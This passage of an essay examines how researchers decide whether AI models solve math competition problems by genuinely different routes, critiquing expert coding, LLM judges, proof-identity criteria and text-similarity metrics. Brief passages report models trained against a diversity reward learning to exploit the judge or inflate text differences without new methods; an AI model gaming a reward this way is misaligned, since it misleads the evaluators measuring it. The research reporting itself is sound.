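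The paper's sample coding of this problem appears to contain a mistake. GPT-5.4 produced two solutions. One subtracts the three corners from XYZ, and both AI coders correctly assigned it to the decomposition route. The other splits the overlap into a central triangle, whose corners are the midpoints of the sides of ACE, and three congruent triangles around it. The central triangle has a quarter of the area of ACE, or 6√3/32, and each of the others has an area of 3√3/32, for a total of 15√3/32. Both AI coders assigned this solution to the transformation route, and the final coding kept that label.

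The solution does not transform the figure. It splits the overlap into the same four triangles that Yang and colleagues list first among the key steps of the decomposition route, as does Art of Problem Solving's "Area Addition" solution. One could argue for the partition route, since GPT-5.4 relies on symmetry and ratios between areas, but the transformation label is much harder to defend. An AI coder may have mistaken the solution's similar triangles, with their scale factor of 1/2, for a transformation, but similar triangles appear among the tools of the decomposition route.

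The likely error affects both the count of routes a model uses and comparisons between models. GPT-5.4 gets credit for two routes on this problem when it arguably used one. If another model had made the same split and received the decomposition label, the two models would appear to reason differently. A single example can't show how common such errors are, but this one passed two AI coders and the final coding, and the researchers chose it to demonstrate how to tell similar solutions apart.

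They use the same hexagon to show that a solution can be invalid even when its final answer is correct. But their example, a solution by Claude Opus 4.6, has a wrong final answer. It reaches 15√3/32 partway through, then abandons it for 3√3/8. The table of results for each problem accurately shows no correct solution by Claude in that condition.

### Inclusion-exclusion on the cube towers

The coding of the cube problem is a matter of judgement more than an error. From the 6,561 colourings, GPT-5.4 subtracts the towers with at least three red cubes (3,489), at least four blue (1,697) or at least five green (577). Some towers break two of these limits, so the subtraction removes them twice. GPT-5.4 therefore adds back the 406 with too many red and blue cubes and the 56 with too many red and green. The result is

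6,561 − 3,489 − 1,697 − 577 + 406 + 56 = 1,260.

This technique is called inclusion-exclusion. Yang and colleagues count it as casework because they accept "complementary counting based on cases" as equivalent in their note on the casework route. Both methods deal with the colours one at a time, but the casework solution splits the problem by which cube is left over and adds three cases that can't overlap. GPT-5.4's solution doesn't use the leftover cube. It starts with a count that includes thousands of towers the child couldn't build, and it has to correct for overlaps. Judged by its decisive move, it seems closer to a third route.

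In the note, the coders also treat generating functions, which encode a count in the coefficients of a polynomial, as the same division into cases, written in algebra. Neither written solution on Art of Problem Solving's page for this problem uses generating functions or complementary counting. The coders may have foreseen these methods or added the note after seeing them in the models' solutions.

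The coders were more generous with Problem 19 of the 2016 AMC 12A, where a player moves one step right or left on each of eight coin tosses and the solver must find the probability of reaching 4. DeepSeek counted the successful sequences with a recursion, adding the counts for a step right and a step left. The coders called this a new route, although one of their reference routes for the problem reads the counts off Pascal's triangle, where each entry is also the sum of two neighbours. Because labels apply only within a problem, the coders don't have to be equally strict from one problem to the next. A sum such as 217 routes, or one model's total, therefore combines counts made to somewhat different standards.

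Human review doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding which route a solution used. Problem 14 of the 2022 AMC 10B asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 25 a set can contain if no member is the sum of two other members or twice another member. The answer is 13. One reference route pairs numbers that add up to the largest member. The other shifts the whole set by its smallest member and counts how many numbers can fit. Claude used the shift. GPT-5.4 coded Claude's solution as pairing, Gemini coded it as shifting, and the human reviewers agreed with Gemini. Their decision seems sensible, but the coders' note on the pairing route also covers shifting by a selected element, which supports GPT-5.4's coding.

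Gemini 3.1 Pro's solution to this problem sorts the numbers into chains in which each number exceeds the previous one by the set's smallest member. No two neighbours in a chain can both belong to the set, which limits the set's size. The reviewers admitted that this resembles the shifting route but classed it as new, partly because it shows "a higher degree of mathematical creativity", which isn't part of the definition they were applying.

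### What the extra work buys

Readers can challenge these decisions because Yang and colleagues wrote them down. A curator who disagrees about inclusion-exclusion can change one note, recode the affected solutions and see whether any conclusion changes. The numbering on a wiki page doesn't record why an editor kept two solutions apart, so readers can't challenge it in the same way. The coders also check whether two arguments depend on different ideas, which is what an evaluator cares about. They grouped eight posted solutions to the hexagon problem into three routes that most mathematicians would recognise, though they might disagree about where one solution belongs.

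The main drawback is the expert labour required, which kept the set to 80 problems. Thirteen of these have only one reference route, leaving 67 with two or more. Only two routes are listed for 24 of those, and a stricter reader who merged the two would no longer count the problem as multi-route. A set this small gives only rough estimates. If two models took the same route on half of the 67 items, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 12 percentage points. Comparisons by area would be even less precise, because each area has only 14 to 19 problems.

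Yang and colleagues also revised a small number of routes after the models' solutions suggested new distinctions or equivalences. Leikin's approach allows for this, since an expert solution space is supposed to grow. Such revisions are riskier in an evaluation, because the coders are changing the categories while looking at the answers they will sort. If they merge two routes after seeing a model use both, that model's count goes down, and if they split one, it may go up. A curator can limit the problem by fixing the routes before running any model, dating every later change, and reporting results under both the original and revised routes.

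## The view that a language model can group the solutions

The simplest argument for using a language model is that expert time no longer limits the number of problems, as it did for the hand-coded set of 80. To cover 382 problems, Petrov and colleagues used about 120 hours of GPU time to run models and judges on their own machines. They also spent roughly $5,000 on commercial models, mostly to rerun the models under test with different prompts.

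Automated grouping is also easy to repeat. A curator who wants a stricter definition of a route can change a sentence in the judge's instructions and regroup the solutions to every problem, whereas human coders would have to reread them.

Petrov and colleagues argue that there is no one true grouping, because whether two proofs share an approach depends on how finely one compares them. On this view, it is enough that the judge groups solutions consistently and that mathematicians find the groups sensible.

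### From posts to groups

The 382 problems come from MathArena and from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, some of them reworded. For each one, Petrov and colleagues collected human solutions from AoPS posts or official sources. They dropped problems without a public solution and about 60 whose rewording made the original solutions hard to carry over.

GPT-OSS-120B then summarises each solution at three levels. The "family" is the broad style, such as algebraic or combinatorial. The "backbone" is the main structural move, and the "closing engine" is the theorem or step that turns this move into the conclusion. In the bijection solution to the cube problem, the backbone would be putting the spare cube on top, and the closing engine would be the formula for arranging objects with repeats. The casework solution would have the same family and closing engine, but its backbone would be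 splitting into cases by the colour of the missing cube. The model's instructions forbid solving the problem or filling in missing steps, and require short quotations as evidence.

In a separate request, the model receives all the summaries for a problem and groups the solutions, mainly by backbone. It separates solutions with the same backbone only if they finish in essentially different, non-routine ways. Changes of notation, order or minor lemmas don't create a new group. If the model can't state a clear difference in method, it should put the solutions in the same group.

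An incorrect proof goes in the group for the method its writer seems to have intended. This makes sketchy forum posts usable, but a failed attempt can add a route nobody has shown to work. A curator building multi-route items would need to check at least one complete solution in each group.

For their test of variety on the 119 problems with at least three human groups, Petrov and colleagues take four solutions from each model, count the correct ones, and calculate the entropy of their spread over the groups:

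H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of the model's solutions in group j. If all four are in one group, H is 0. With natural logarithms, a split of three and one gives 0.56, and a split of two and two gives 0.69. The highest average for any model was 0.41. If the judge wrongly moves one of four matching solutions into another group, it therefore credits the model with more variety on that problem than any model showed on average.

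Other researchers have given their judges different rules. *FlowBalance* (2026) describes a similar summarise-then-group procedure, and its instructions list generating functions and direct counting as different strategies. On the cube problem, Yang and colleagues' coders treated generating functions as equivalent to casework. The two sets of rules could give different numbers of routes for the same solutions, even when applied correctly.

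*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) replaces grouping with a fixed list of 30 strategy labels, based on standard books about problem solving. Each solution typically receives three to five labels. The labels mean the same thing on every problem, which makes solutions easier to compare across a test set. But if two solutions share two labels out of four, someone still has to decide whether they follow the same route.

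### One pair in eight

A judge that sees all the solutions at once may group two of them differently depending on which other solutions are present. Petrov and colleagues instruct the judge to avoid this, then test whether it does. They have it group all the solutions to a problem, then group up to five random subsets from scratch, and they compare the results with the Rand index. They run this test with three kinds of input.

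| What the judge reads | Human solutions only | Human and model solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| Full solutions | 82.3% | 79.4% |
| Keywords for techniques | 79.1% | 80.0% |

Petrov and colleagues think that full solutions distract the judge with details that have little to do with the main idea, especially when there are many long texts to compare. Keywords give too little detail. On the hexagon problem, "similar triangles" and "area ratios" could describe several of the routes, and telling them apart would take a sentence or two about how each solution uses these ideas. The summaries include that explanation and leave out most of the algebra.

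Even with summaries, the judge's groupings differ between runs on roughly one pair of solutions in eight. For example, if one run puts six solutions into two groups of three and another moves one solution into a group of its own, two of the 15 pairs change. The Rand index is then 86.7%, close to the average in the test. Such a change could affect the 119 problems, since a problem with exactly three human groups on one run might have only two on another.

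Chance also accounts for part of these scores. If a judge assigned solutions at random to three equally likely groups, two of its groupings would agree on about 56% of pairs. Comparing scores across the three inputs is more informative than looking at how far any score is from zero.

A judge would score 100% if it put every solution in a single group or sorted them only by whether they contained a diagram. Petrov and colleagues checked the groups by hand to rule out such cases and found the divisions mathematically sensible. This check could still miss a subtler error, because a judge that uses the same summary both times may put a solution in the same wrong group twice if the summary leaves out the decisive step.

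### Items without an archive

A curator can also start with only the problem and have a model propose the routes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* with the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the dataset that Hugging Face took down after AoPS complained. They wanted to study variety in models' methods, but measures based on wording, equations or embeddings often responded to phrasing instead.

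They count two solutions as different approaches if the solutions differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra in one and geometry in the other;
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solver sets up the problem, for example with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution;
- the representational viewpoint, such as coordinates or synthetic geometry (reasoning directly about the figure).

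The filter has four stages. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempts each problem 16 times, and the researchers discard problems that it solves less than 20% of the time or that need only very short solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then proposes four plans for solving each remaining problem. Qwen3-4B makes eight attempts with each plan, and the researchers keep a plan if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. Finally, GPT-5.2 judges whether the remaining plans are really different, and the researchers keep problems with at least three distinct plans.

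This left 2,469 problems, of which Lee and colleagues set aside 469 for evaluation. The GPT-5.2 calls cost about $110, or one and a half cents per starting problem. On 50 problems that people had also labelled, the distinctness judge had 96% precision and 87% recall, so it accepted few cases that people rejected but missed about one in eight of those they accepted.

Harder problems were more likely to have three workable plans. Only 9 of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, had three, compared with about a third of those from MATH and 328 of 675 from OlympiadBench. This suggests that the AoPS wiki lists few solutions to olympiad problems more because few people contribute than because few methods exist.

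Lee and colleagues have a small model, Qwen3-4B, carry out every plan, so they have more evidence for each route than the fact that someone once posted it. They tell the model to follow the plan and to stop if a step doesn't work. But the filter checks only the final answer, so a plan can still be accepted if the model abandons it without saying so and solves the problem in its usual way.

The filter may also count more approaches as different than the judge that later groups the solutions. When comparing plans, GPT-5.2 is instructed to treat different interpretations as different approaches, such as using a line's slope as the tangent of an angle and using the angle the line makes with the x-axis. When grouping finished solutions, the same model is instructed to merge them whenever a distinction is ambiguous or mostly a matter of presentation. Lee and colleagues added this rule because simpler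 prompts had led the judge to split solutions over notation and equivalent reformulations. The rule makes sense for grouping, but a problem could enter the set with three routes and have only two once the solutions are written and grouped.

### Checking that a solution uses the route it names

Petrov and colleagues use a check that would help with abandoned plans. They ask a model to solve a problem with a technique taken from the human solutions, using up to four techniques per problem. GPT-OSS-120B then decides whether the finished solution depends on that technique. An equivalent method counts, but a passing mention of the technique or a different method presented under its name does not.

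To see how reliable these decisions were, they had GPT-5.4 repeat the check on 100 randomly chosen solutions that had already passed the correctness test. The two models agreed on 86. After reading the other 14, the researchers sided with GPT-OSS-120B on five and with GPT-5.4 on nine, which gives GPT-OSS-120B an estimated accuracy of 91%.

In all nine errors, the solution either started with the requested technique, reached a dead end and finished another way, or used the technique only for a minor step. Suppose a model is told to solve the cube problem with generating functions. It writes down a polynomial for each colour, abandons the multiplication, and counts by cases. GPT-OSS-120B might accept this as a solution by generating functions because it contains the polynomials. Errors like this make models seem better at following a requested route than they are. In the five cases where GPT-5.4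 was wrong instead, it had been too strict, for instance because the solution never named the technique or the description of the technique was vague.

The 91% figure also depends on the judges being right whenever they agreed. In the study by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers confirmed only about 85% of the route labels on which two AI coders agreed. Choosing among several routes is probably harder than answering yes or no about one, so the same rate may not apply here. If it did, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy would be closer to 78%.

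Even so, a curator who started with proposed plans could use this check to discard solutions that reached the answer by another method. Lee and colleagues' filter would then provide better evidence that each route can be carried out.

### People and judges on the same eighty pairs

Lee and colleagues compared their grouping judge with human readers. They chose 20 MATH problems and, for each one, four pairs of correct solutions written by models. The researchers judged that two of each problem's pairs shared an approach and two didn't. Seventeen graduate students, all with at least a bachelor's degree in a field related to engineering, then labelled the pairs without seeing the researchers' labels, with two students working independently on each pair.

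The two readers agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. If they chose "same" and "different" about equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance, and the kappa would be about 0.6. That is fair agreement, but it leaves considerable room for dispute, especially in geometry and in counting and probability, where the readers agreed on only 67% of pairs, compared with 91% in intermediate algebra.

The researchers settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves. GPT-5.2 matched the resulting reference labels on 85% of all pairs. It made two errors on the 64 clear cases, which is strong evidence that it can recognise an obvious difference in method.

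The judge matched the researchers on just six of the 16 pairs that had divided the readers. Its overall score of 85% means 68 correct answers, and 62 of those came from the clear cases. With so few disputed pairs, the poor result could easily be bad luck, and the researchers' rulings may be debatable. Still, it suggests that a judge's verdict shouldn't settle a case that people find hard.

Pairs of solutions in an archive may be harder to classify, on average, than the pairs in this study. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if one model's solutions to it provided two clear enough examples of a shared approach and two of different approaches. A curator has to classify every solution on the page, including those that mix methods.

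### When the judge thinks like the models

The most serious objection is that the judge may share the habits of the models it judges, since language models learn from much of the same text. If they all tend to treat two methods as interchangeable, the judge may group those methods together, and the models will seem to agree more than a mathematician would think they do. If the judge instead separates methods over a difference that mathematicians would ignore, the models can seem to agree less. In a study of whether models reason alike, either error would bias the main measurement.

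A training experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a judge's preferences can distort what a model learns. They gave a small Qwen model extra reward for correct solutions that a larger Qwen model placed in small groups, hoping that the small model would learn a wider range of methods. They then estimated how many routes would appear among 16 correct solutions. That number fell by 18% during training according to the larger model, and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training. The small model had apparently learned to write solutions that looked much more different to the larger Qwen model than to GPT-5.2.

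This doesn't show that judges favour models from their own family. Before the training, the Qwen judge had found fewer routes in the small Qwen model's solutions than GPT-5.2 had. An ordinary evaluation also doesn't train a model to score well with the judge. But the same problem could arise if developers trained their models against a published grouping prompt.

One reply is to repeat the work with a judge from another company. Lee and colleagues reran the filtering and grouping with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and their conclusions held. Claude also matched 85% of the human reference labels, but it got about seven of the clear pairs and five of the disputed ones wrong, compared with two and ten for GPT-5.2, so the two judges must have disagreed on at least ten of the 80 pairs.

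Those disagreements can change the result of a close comparison. Lee and colleagues trained four versions of one model by different methods, and both judges counted fewer routes in all four than in the untrained model. Of the four, GPT-5.2 counted the most routes in the version rewarded for using varied equations, an average of 1.88 in 16 correct solutions. Claude ranked that version last, with 1.71. The gaps between most of the versions were no larger than the variation between training runs, so neither ranking means much. An evaluator can have some confidence in a large difference that both judges find, but should be wary of a small one found by either.

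Petrov and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their judge reads summaries, so a model's characteristic layout and phrasing are less likely to influence the grouping. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the thirteen models tested, but its own grouping ranked it only eighth for variety, which gives no sign of favouritism. However, it solved only 41% of the problems, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge can summarise a proof it couldn't have found, but it may miss the decisive step. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that judges could become less reliable as models develop new ways of writing proofs.

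Human solutions offer some protection because they introduce methods a model might not propose. Lee and colleagues illustrate their grouping with six model-written solutions to a problem about a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. The bisector of the angle at C meets AB at D, and the solver must find CD. All six solutions begin with the angle bisector theorem, which gives AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then use a formula for the length of a bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem, and one uses the law of cosines. They all reach 4√10.

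None of the six solutions takes the shortest route. Since 9² + 12² = 15², the triangle has a right angle at B, so BCD is a right triangle with legs 12 and 4, and Pythagoras's theorem gives CD² = 144 + 16 = 160. Several solutions point out that ABC is a right triangle, though two of those mistakenly put the right angle at A, and none uses this fact to find CD. Even if a judge grouped the six solutions perfectly, the item would still lack a route that many people would see first.

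Archives have gaps too. About a quarter of the correct model solutions that Petrov and colleagues examined did not fit any group of human solutions. Starting with human solutions and then adding routes proposed by several models would give a curator a fuller list than either source alone. A language model could group the solutions first, and a second model from another company could check the grouping. People would need to review the cases where the two models disagree and a sample of those where they agree, because both models could make the same mistake.

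## When two written solutions count as different routes

Wiki editors, expert coders and language models can all sort solutions into routes, but checking their work requires some idea of what makes two solutions different. Logicians have looked for a general criterion for more than a century, and evaluators have tried several practical ones. The implications of each criterion are easier to see in very short solutions, such as those to the triangle problem that Lee and colleagues used. The sides are AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, and the solver has to find the length of the angle bisector CD. Here are five ways to show that CD² = 160.

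- **Length formula.** A standard formula for angle bisectors gives CD² = AC × BC × (1 − AB²/(AC + BC)²) = 180 × 8/9.
- **Stewart's theorem.** The bisector divides AB in the ratio 15:12, so AD = 5 and DB = 4. Stewart's theorem, which holds for any line from a corner to the opposite side, then gives 9 × (CD² + 5 × 4) = 15² × 4 + 12² × 5 = 1,620.
- **Law of cosines.** The three sides give cos A = 3/5. With AD = 5 again, triangle ACD gives CD² = 15² + 5² − 2 × 15 × 5 × 3/5.
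- **Pythagoras.** Since 9² + 12² = 15², the angle at B is a right angle. With DB = 4, CD² = 12² + 4².
- **Half-angle.** The right angle at B gives cos C = 12/15 = 4/5, so cos²(C/2) = (1 + 4/5)/2 = 9/10. In the right triangle BCD, CD = 12/cos(C/2), so CD² = 144/(9/10).

### What logicians mean by the same proof

David Hilbert drafted a twenty-fourth problem for the list he presented in Paris in 1900, then left it out. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notes a century later. The problem was to find a way to show that a given proof is the simplest possible. Hilbert also advised that when a theorem has two proofs, mathematicians should keep working until they have derived each from the other, or until it is clear which different conditions and aids the proofs use.

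On the triangle problem, Hilbert's advice would group the length formula with Stewart's theorem, because the theorem gives the formula when the line is an angle bisector. The Pythagoras solution would be separate, because it needs the right angle at B. But Hilbert doesn't say how much work a derivation may take. On the cube problem, sorting the nine-cube arrangements by their top cube turns the bijection into the casework. Some readers would call that sorting a trivial step, and others a new idea.

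In the early 1970s the logician Dag Prawitz proposed a precise criterion for when two formal proofs are the same, which Došen explains in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*. The criterion relies on removing detours, such as proving a general statement only to apply it to one case, when one could argue about that case directly. A proof with no detours left is in normal form. Prawitz conjectured that two derivations represent the same proof exactly when they have the same normal form.

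This criterion gives a sensible result for the 2024 AIME problem in which one reference route uses Hensel's lemma and another lifts a solution directly. If a writer proves the lemma and then applies it to n⁴ + 1, removing the detour should leave something close to the direct calculation. If the writer only cites the lemma, there is no proof to unfold, and the two solutions stay different. But the criterion is very strict. On the hexagon problem, removing detours never turns a solution that adds areas into one that subtracts them, so they would count as two routes, although Yang and colleagues sensibly counted them as one.

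Joachim Lambek suggested a different test, based on how far a proof generalises. Došen illustrates it with the inference "p and p, therefore p", which has two proofs because the conclusion can come from either the left-hand p or the right-hand p. If the two letters can differ, the first proof becomes "p and q, therefore p" and the second becomes "p and q, therefore q". These conclusions differ, so the proofs are different by Lambek's test.

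Lambek was thinking of formal logic, but an informal version, comparing what else each solution would prove, works surprisingly well on competition solutions. The length formula, Stewart's theorem and the law of cosines work in any triangle, whereas the Pythagoras and half-angle solutions need a right angle at B. For the cube problem, suppose the child leaves out two cubes instead of one. The casework still works, with six cases for the missing pair, but the bijection fails because a spare red cube and a spare blue cube can go on top in either order, so one tower matches two arrangements of all nine cubes. This difference is a better reason to count the two routes as separate than how they look on the page.

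Neither criterion has become a routine tool. According to Došen, the two agree only in limited parts of logic, and normalisation works poorly in classical logic, which competitors use whenever they argue by contradiction. Straßburger discusses another candidate, proof nets, which represent a proof as a graph and so leave out the order of independent steps. All three apply to formal derivations, so they can't be used directly on the prose solutions that AoPS users write.

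Mathematicians haven't settled on an informal criterion either. Timothy Gowers asked on his blog when two proofs are essentially the same, and Terence Tao replied with at least four possible approaches. Small changes add up, which is a problem for the natural test of whether a few routine changes turn one proof into the other. For example, the length formula is a special case of Stewart's theorem, which follows from applying the law of cosines on both sides of CD. In triangle BCD, the law of cosines is Pythagoras's theorem, because the cosine of a right angle is 0. Each step looks like a rewording, but the chain leads from a solution that works in any triangle to one that doesn't. A curator who merged every close pair would therefore merge solutions that hardly anyone would call the same.

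### Comparing Lean proofs by their lemmas

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can check. A Lean proof names the library lemmas it uses, so one can compare two proofs by their lemmas. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 proofs of three theorems this way: that there are infinitely many primes, that √2 is irrational, and that the whole numbers up to n add up to n(n + 1)/2.

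The most successful measures trace each proof's lemmas and everything those lemmas depend on in the library. One of them divides the number of items that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. Nikolaou chose a base proof for each theorem and labelled the others as rewrites of the same argument, similar arguments or dissimilar ones. The average similarity to the base proof was 1.00 for rewrites, 0.66 for similar arguments and 0.45 for dissimilar ones, and the three groups ranked in that order for all three theorems. Prawitz's criterion did much worse, since no rewrite had the same normal form as its base proof. Lean builds different internal terms when the same argument is worded differently.

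Comparing lemmas also has weaknesses that matter for competition solutions. When Nikolaou spelled out some steps of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, the expanded version scored as less similar to the original than Goldbach's proof, which uses different numbers and a different combinatorial argument. A proof that cites the library's version of Euclid's argument also scored lower than Goldbach's, at 0.66 against 0.88. Competition solutions vary in the same two ways, since some writers spell out what others cite. The scores are also hard to interpret because proofs of the same theorem had an average similarity of 0.58, while proofs of different theorems averaged 0.50. These averages are close mostly because all the proofs rest on the same basic library.

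Comparing what the proofs compute gives almost the opposite result. Given the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof multiplies them, adds 1 and produces a new prime, 211. Furstenberg's 1955 proof uses topology and looks nothing like Euclid's, but Nikolaou found that it also produces 211. Goldbach's proof, which most readers would place closer to Euclid's, produces 17. The match between Euclid and Furstenberg depends on how one carries out a particular lemma, but it shows that two proofs can share a calculation and almost none of their ideas.

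To use any of this on an archive, a curator would have to formalise every solution. Lean's automatic tools might then replace the solver's argument with a different one, and Lean would still accept the proof. Comparing lemmas could also miss the important difference between the two routes on the cube problem, because both use the same formula for arranging objects with repeats. Nikolaou's labels are one person's judgement. He has prepared 51 pairs of proofs for mathematicians to rate but hasn't yet collected any ratings.

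### Measuring differences in the text

Most researchers who want to measure variety in models' solutions do something much cheaper and compare the texts. A common surface measure lists every pair of neighbouring words in each solution and calculates the share of word pairs that the two solutions don't have in common. Consider three very short solutions to the triangle problem:

- The bisector theorem gives AD = 5 and DB = 4, so by Stewart's theorem CD² = 160.
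- The bisector theorem gives AD = 5 and DB = 4, so by Pythagoras's theorem CD² = 160.
- Angle C's bisector cuts AB into lengths 5 and 4. Triangle BCD is right-angled, with hypotenuse √(12² + 4²) = 4√10.

The two texts that use Pythagoras are 0.97 apart, close to the maximum distance of 1. The Stewart text and the Pythagoras text above it are only 0.21 apart, because they differ in a single word.

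I made these texts up to show the problem, but Lee and colleagues found both parts of it in real solutions. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of set-up, such as restated conditions and standard opening steps. On the median problem in their human-labelled set, a word in one correct solution appeared, on average, in 61.2% of all the correct solutions. The surface measures were much worse at telling same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs in the half of the problems with above-median overlap. Some of the shared text is unnecessary. For example, all four of the printed triangle solutions that use the length formula first calculate AD and DB, which the formula doesn't need.

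To test the effect of wording, the researchers had solutions reworded while keeping the same approach. Small local changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to move pairs with the same approach further apart than the original pairs with different approaches. Changing the whole style of presentation moved them only slightly further apart.

They also tested how well the measures rank sets of solutions. Each comparison uses two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem. One set contains one more approach than the other and should get the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. The measures did well at ranking two approaches above one, but much less well at ranking three above two or four above three.

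Part of that decline comes from how pairs are counted. Four solutions form six pairs. No pair combines different approaches if all four solutions use the same one, but four pairs do if the solutions split evenly between two. A third approach raises the number only to five, and a fourth raises it to six. A measure that averages over pairs therefore has to detect a change a quarter as large as the change from one approach to two, so noise affects it more. Scoring pairs individually avoids this problem, and the measures did about as well there as on the easiest comparison of sets. The measures therefore carry some information about routes, but not enough for a curator to decide whether an item has two routes or three. GPT-5.2 produced the correct groupings for these tests, so the groupings are least reliable where people disagree.

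### Reasoning Path Divergence

A more ambitious measure removes the wording of solutions before comparing them. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Reasoning Path Divergence* to automatically choose several different solutions to each problem for use as training data. Their method has three stages.

1. A language model, Qwen3-14B, turns each solution into a short list of step summaries.
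2. A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. For each step in the shorter list, the program finds the closest step in the longer list. The average of these smallest distances is the score.

If the shorter list has steps a₁ to aₘ, and d(a, b) is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, the score is

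D = (1/m) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ).

Starting from the shorter list keeps a solution close to a more detailed version of itself, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. Both are sensible choices, but the average gives a routine step as much weight as the decisive one. Suppose the summary of the bijection has two steps, pairing towers with arrangements of nine and applying the counting formula. The pairing step might be 0.5 from the closest step in the casework, and the counting step 0.1 from its counterpart, which gives a score of 0.3. If both summaries also included two set-up steps, each 0.1 from its counterpart, the score would fall to 0.2, although the routes would be no more alike.

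The measure would also work poorly on the official solution to the cube problem, which contains both routes. Every step of the bijection and of the casework has a close match there, so the official solution would seem to share a route with each, even when the two were far from each other.

In their own test, Ju and colleagues took 100 problems, each with at least ten solutions, and had several methods pick the two most different solutions to each. A judge then decided whether the two solutions used different strategies. Reasoning Path Divergence succeeded on 53 problems, only five more than embeddings of summaries. Embeddings of full solutions succeeded on 40, and random choice on 27.

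The 53% success rate is higher than an earlier check with Qwen3-14B would suggest. That check found that all the solutions followed essentially one strategy for 58% of the 1,600 problems from which the test set was drawn. By that standard, only about 42 of the 100 test problems should have had two solutions with different strategies. Chance in sampling could explain some of the gap, but the two checks probably used different standards for what counts as a separate strategy. If so, the success rate depends partly on how finely the judge divides solutions.

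Lee and colleagues later included the measure in their tests, and it performed worse on the harder comparisons, as the other measures did. On individual pairs of solutions, it did no better than counting shared word pairs, even though it also requires summarising and embedding each step.

A measure also becomes less trustworthy once someone trains a model to score well on it. Lee and colleagues trained one model with a reward for varied wording. In the later part of training, 80.6% of the improvement in its score came from solutions with the same approach becoming less alike in their text. When they rewarded a judge's groupings directly, the model learned to exploit that judge, and GPT-5.2 counted fewer routes than after training for correctness alone.

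### The five criteria in CreativeMath

Written criteria can avoid some of these problems because a reader applies them to the argument. Ye and colleagues put five criteria in the prompt that asked models for new solutions, and gave the judges a reworded version. Any one of them can be enough to make two solutions distinct. The judges answer only yes or no, so nobody can tell which criterion they relied on.

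The clearest criterion is that the solutions use fundamentally different methods, such as algebra and geometry. A judge who took that example literally and compared only branches of mathematics would miss most of the choices that interest an evaluator. The bijection and the casework are both counting arguments, and all five triangle solutions use geometry or trigonometry.

Another criterion is to count solutions as different if their intermediate steps differ significantly, but this can easily count one route as two. In the 2019 AMC 8 problem about a triangle of area 360, the earlier coordinate solution put B at the origin, giving E = (2, 20) and F = (3, 0). Another solver could put A at (0, 0), C at (12, 0) and B at (0, 60), giving E = (2, 30), F = (3, 45) and new equations for both lines in the calculation. Both solvers choose coordinates, find where two lines meet, and get an area of 30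 for triangle EBF, so the route is the same.

Differences in assumptions or conditions are more informative about whether two solutions are different routes, provided the solutions depend on them. The Pythagoras solution needs the right angle at B, but the models' solutions that only mention a right angle would work without it. A curator can check this by deleting the assumption and seeing whether the argument still works.

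Ye and colleagues also count two solutions as different if one generalises to a broader class of problems. This criterion resembles Lambek's test, and the cube problem shows how useful it can be. But the curator has to ask how far the method would generalise, because some writers state a more general result than others who use the same method. A solver who proves the bijection for r red, b blue and g green cubes, then substitutes 2, 3 and 4, has used the same route as one who starts with the numbers.

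The last criterion, that one solution is significantly simpler or more complex than the other, is the hardest to defend. Under it, a three-sentence forum reply and a model's eight-step expansion of that reply could count as two routes, and models could seem to reason differently when they only write differently. Petrov and colleagues had a model shorten proofs as far as possible without changing the argument, and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times more verbose than necessary. They measure conciseness separately from variety, which seems better.

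These criteria do less harm in CreativeMath itself than they would in a comparison of two models, where false differences matter more. Lee and colleagues tell their judge to merge doubtful cases. They also give it a useful rule of thumb, which is that two solutions usually belong together if one sentence explains why both work.

### Counting the same five solutions

Even careful readers can group solutions into routes at different levels of detail. The table shows several defensible ways to group the five triangle solutions. The last column gives the probability that two solvers who each pick one of the five at random take the same route.

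| Basis for grouping | Groups | Routes | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of mathematics | all five together | 1 | 100% |
| Whether the solution needs the right angle | formula, Stewart, cosines / Pythagoras, half-angle | 2 | 52% |
| Whether it finds AD or DB first | Stewart, cosines, Pythagoras / formula, half-angle | 2 | 52% |
| Both of these questions | formula / Stewart, cosines / Pythagoras / half-angle | 4 | 28% |
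| The theorem or formula that gives CD | each solution alone | 5 | 20% |

If two models shared a route half the time on problems like this, that would be about chance under either two-way grouping, but well above chance if each theorem counted as a route. Groupings with the same number of routes can also disagree. The two-way groupings differ on six of the ten pairs of solutions, so their Rand index is only 40%.

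Some of this variation comes from the reader. A contributor to *Only one proof*, a thread on a foundations of mathematics mailing list, doubted that one could classify proofs by reducing them to their essence, because the differences between arguments look smaller to a more powerful mind. For example, an olympiad medallist may see one idea where a school pupil sees three. The reader's purpose also matters. *This proof which is not one* (2025) points out that mathematicians tend to regard a Greek geometric proof rewritten in algebra as essentially the same proof, while historians tend not to.

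An evaluator wants to find out whether two models reason alike, which rules out the extremes in the table. Grouping solutions by branch of mathematics is too coarse to reveal any choice on this problem. Separating the length formula from Stewart's theorem is probably too fine, since one is a special case of the other and a difference may show only which result a model remembered. Choosing among the groupings in between is harder. It would be reasonable to report results under a coarse and a fine grouping, both fixed before anyone runs the models.

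### A procedure for checking an item

No single study offers a complete test, but a curator could combine the parts that have worked best.

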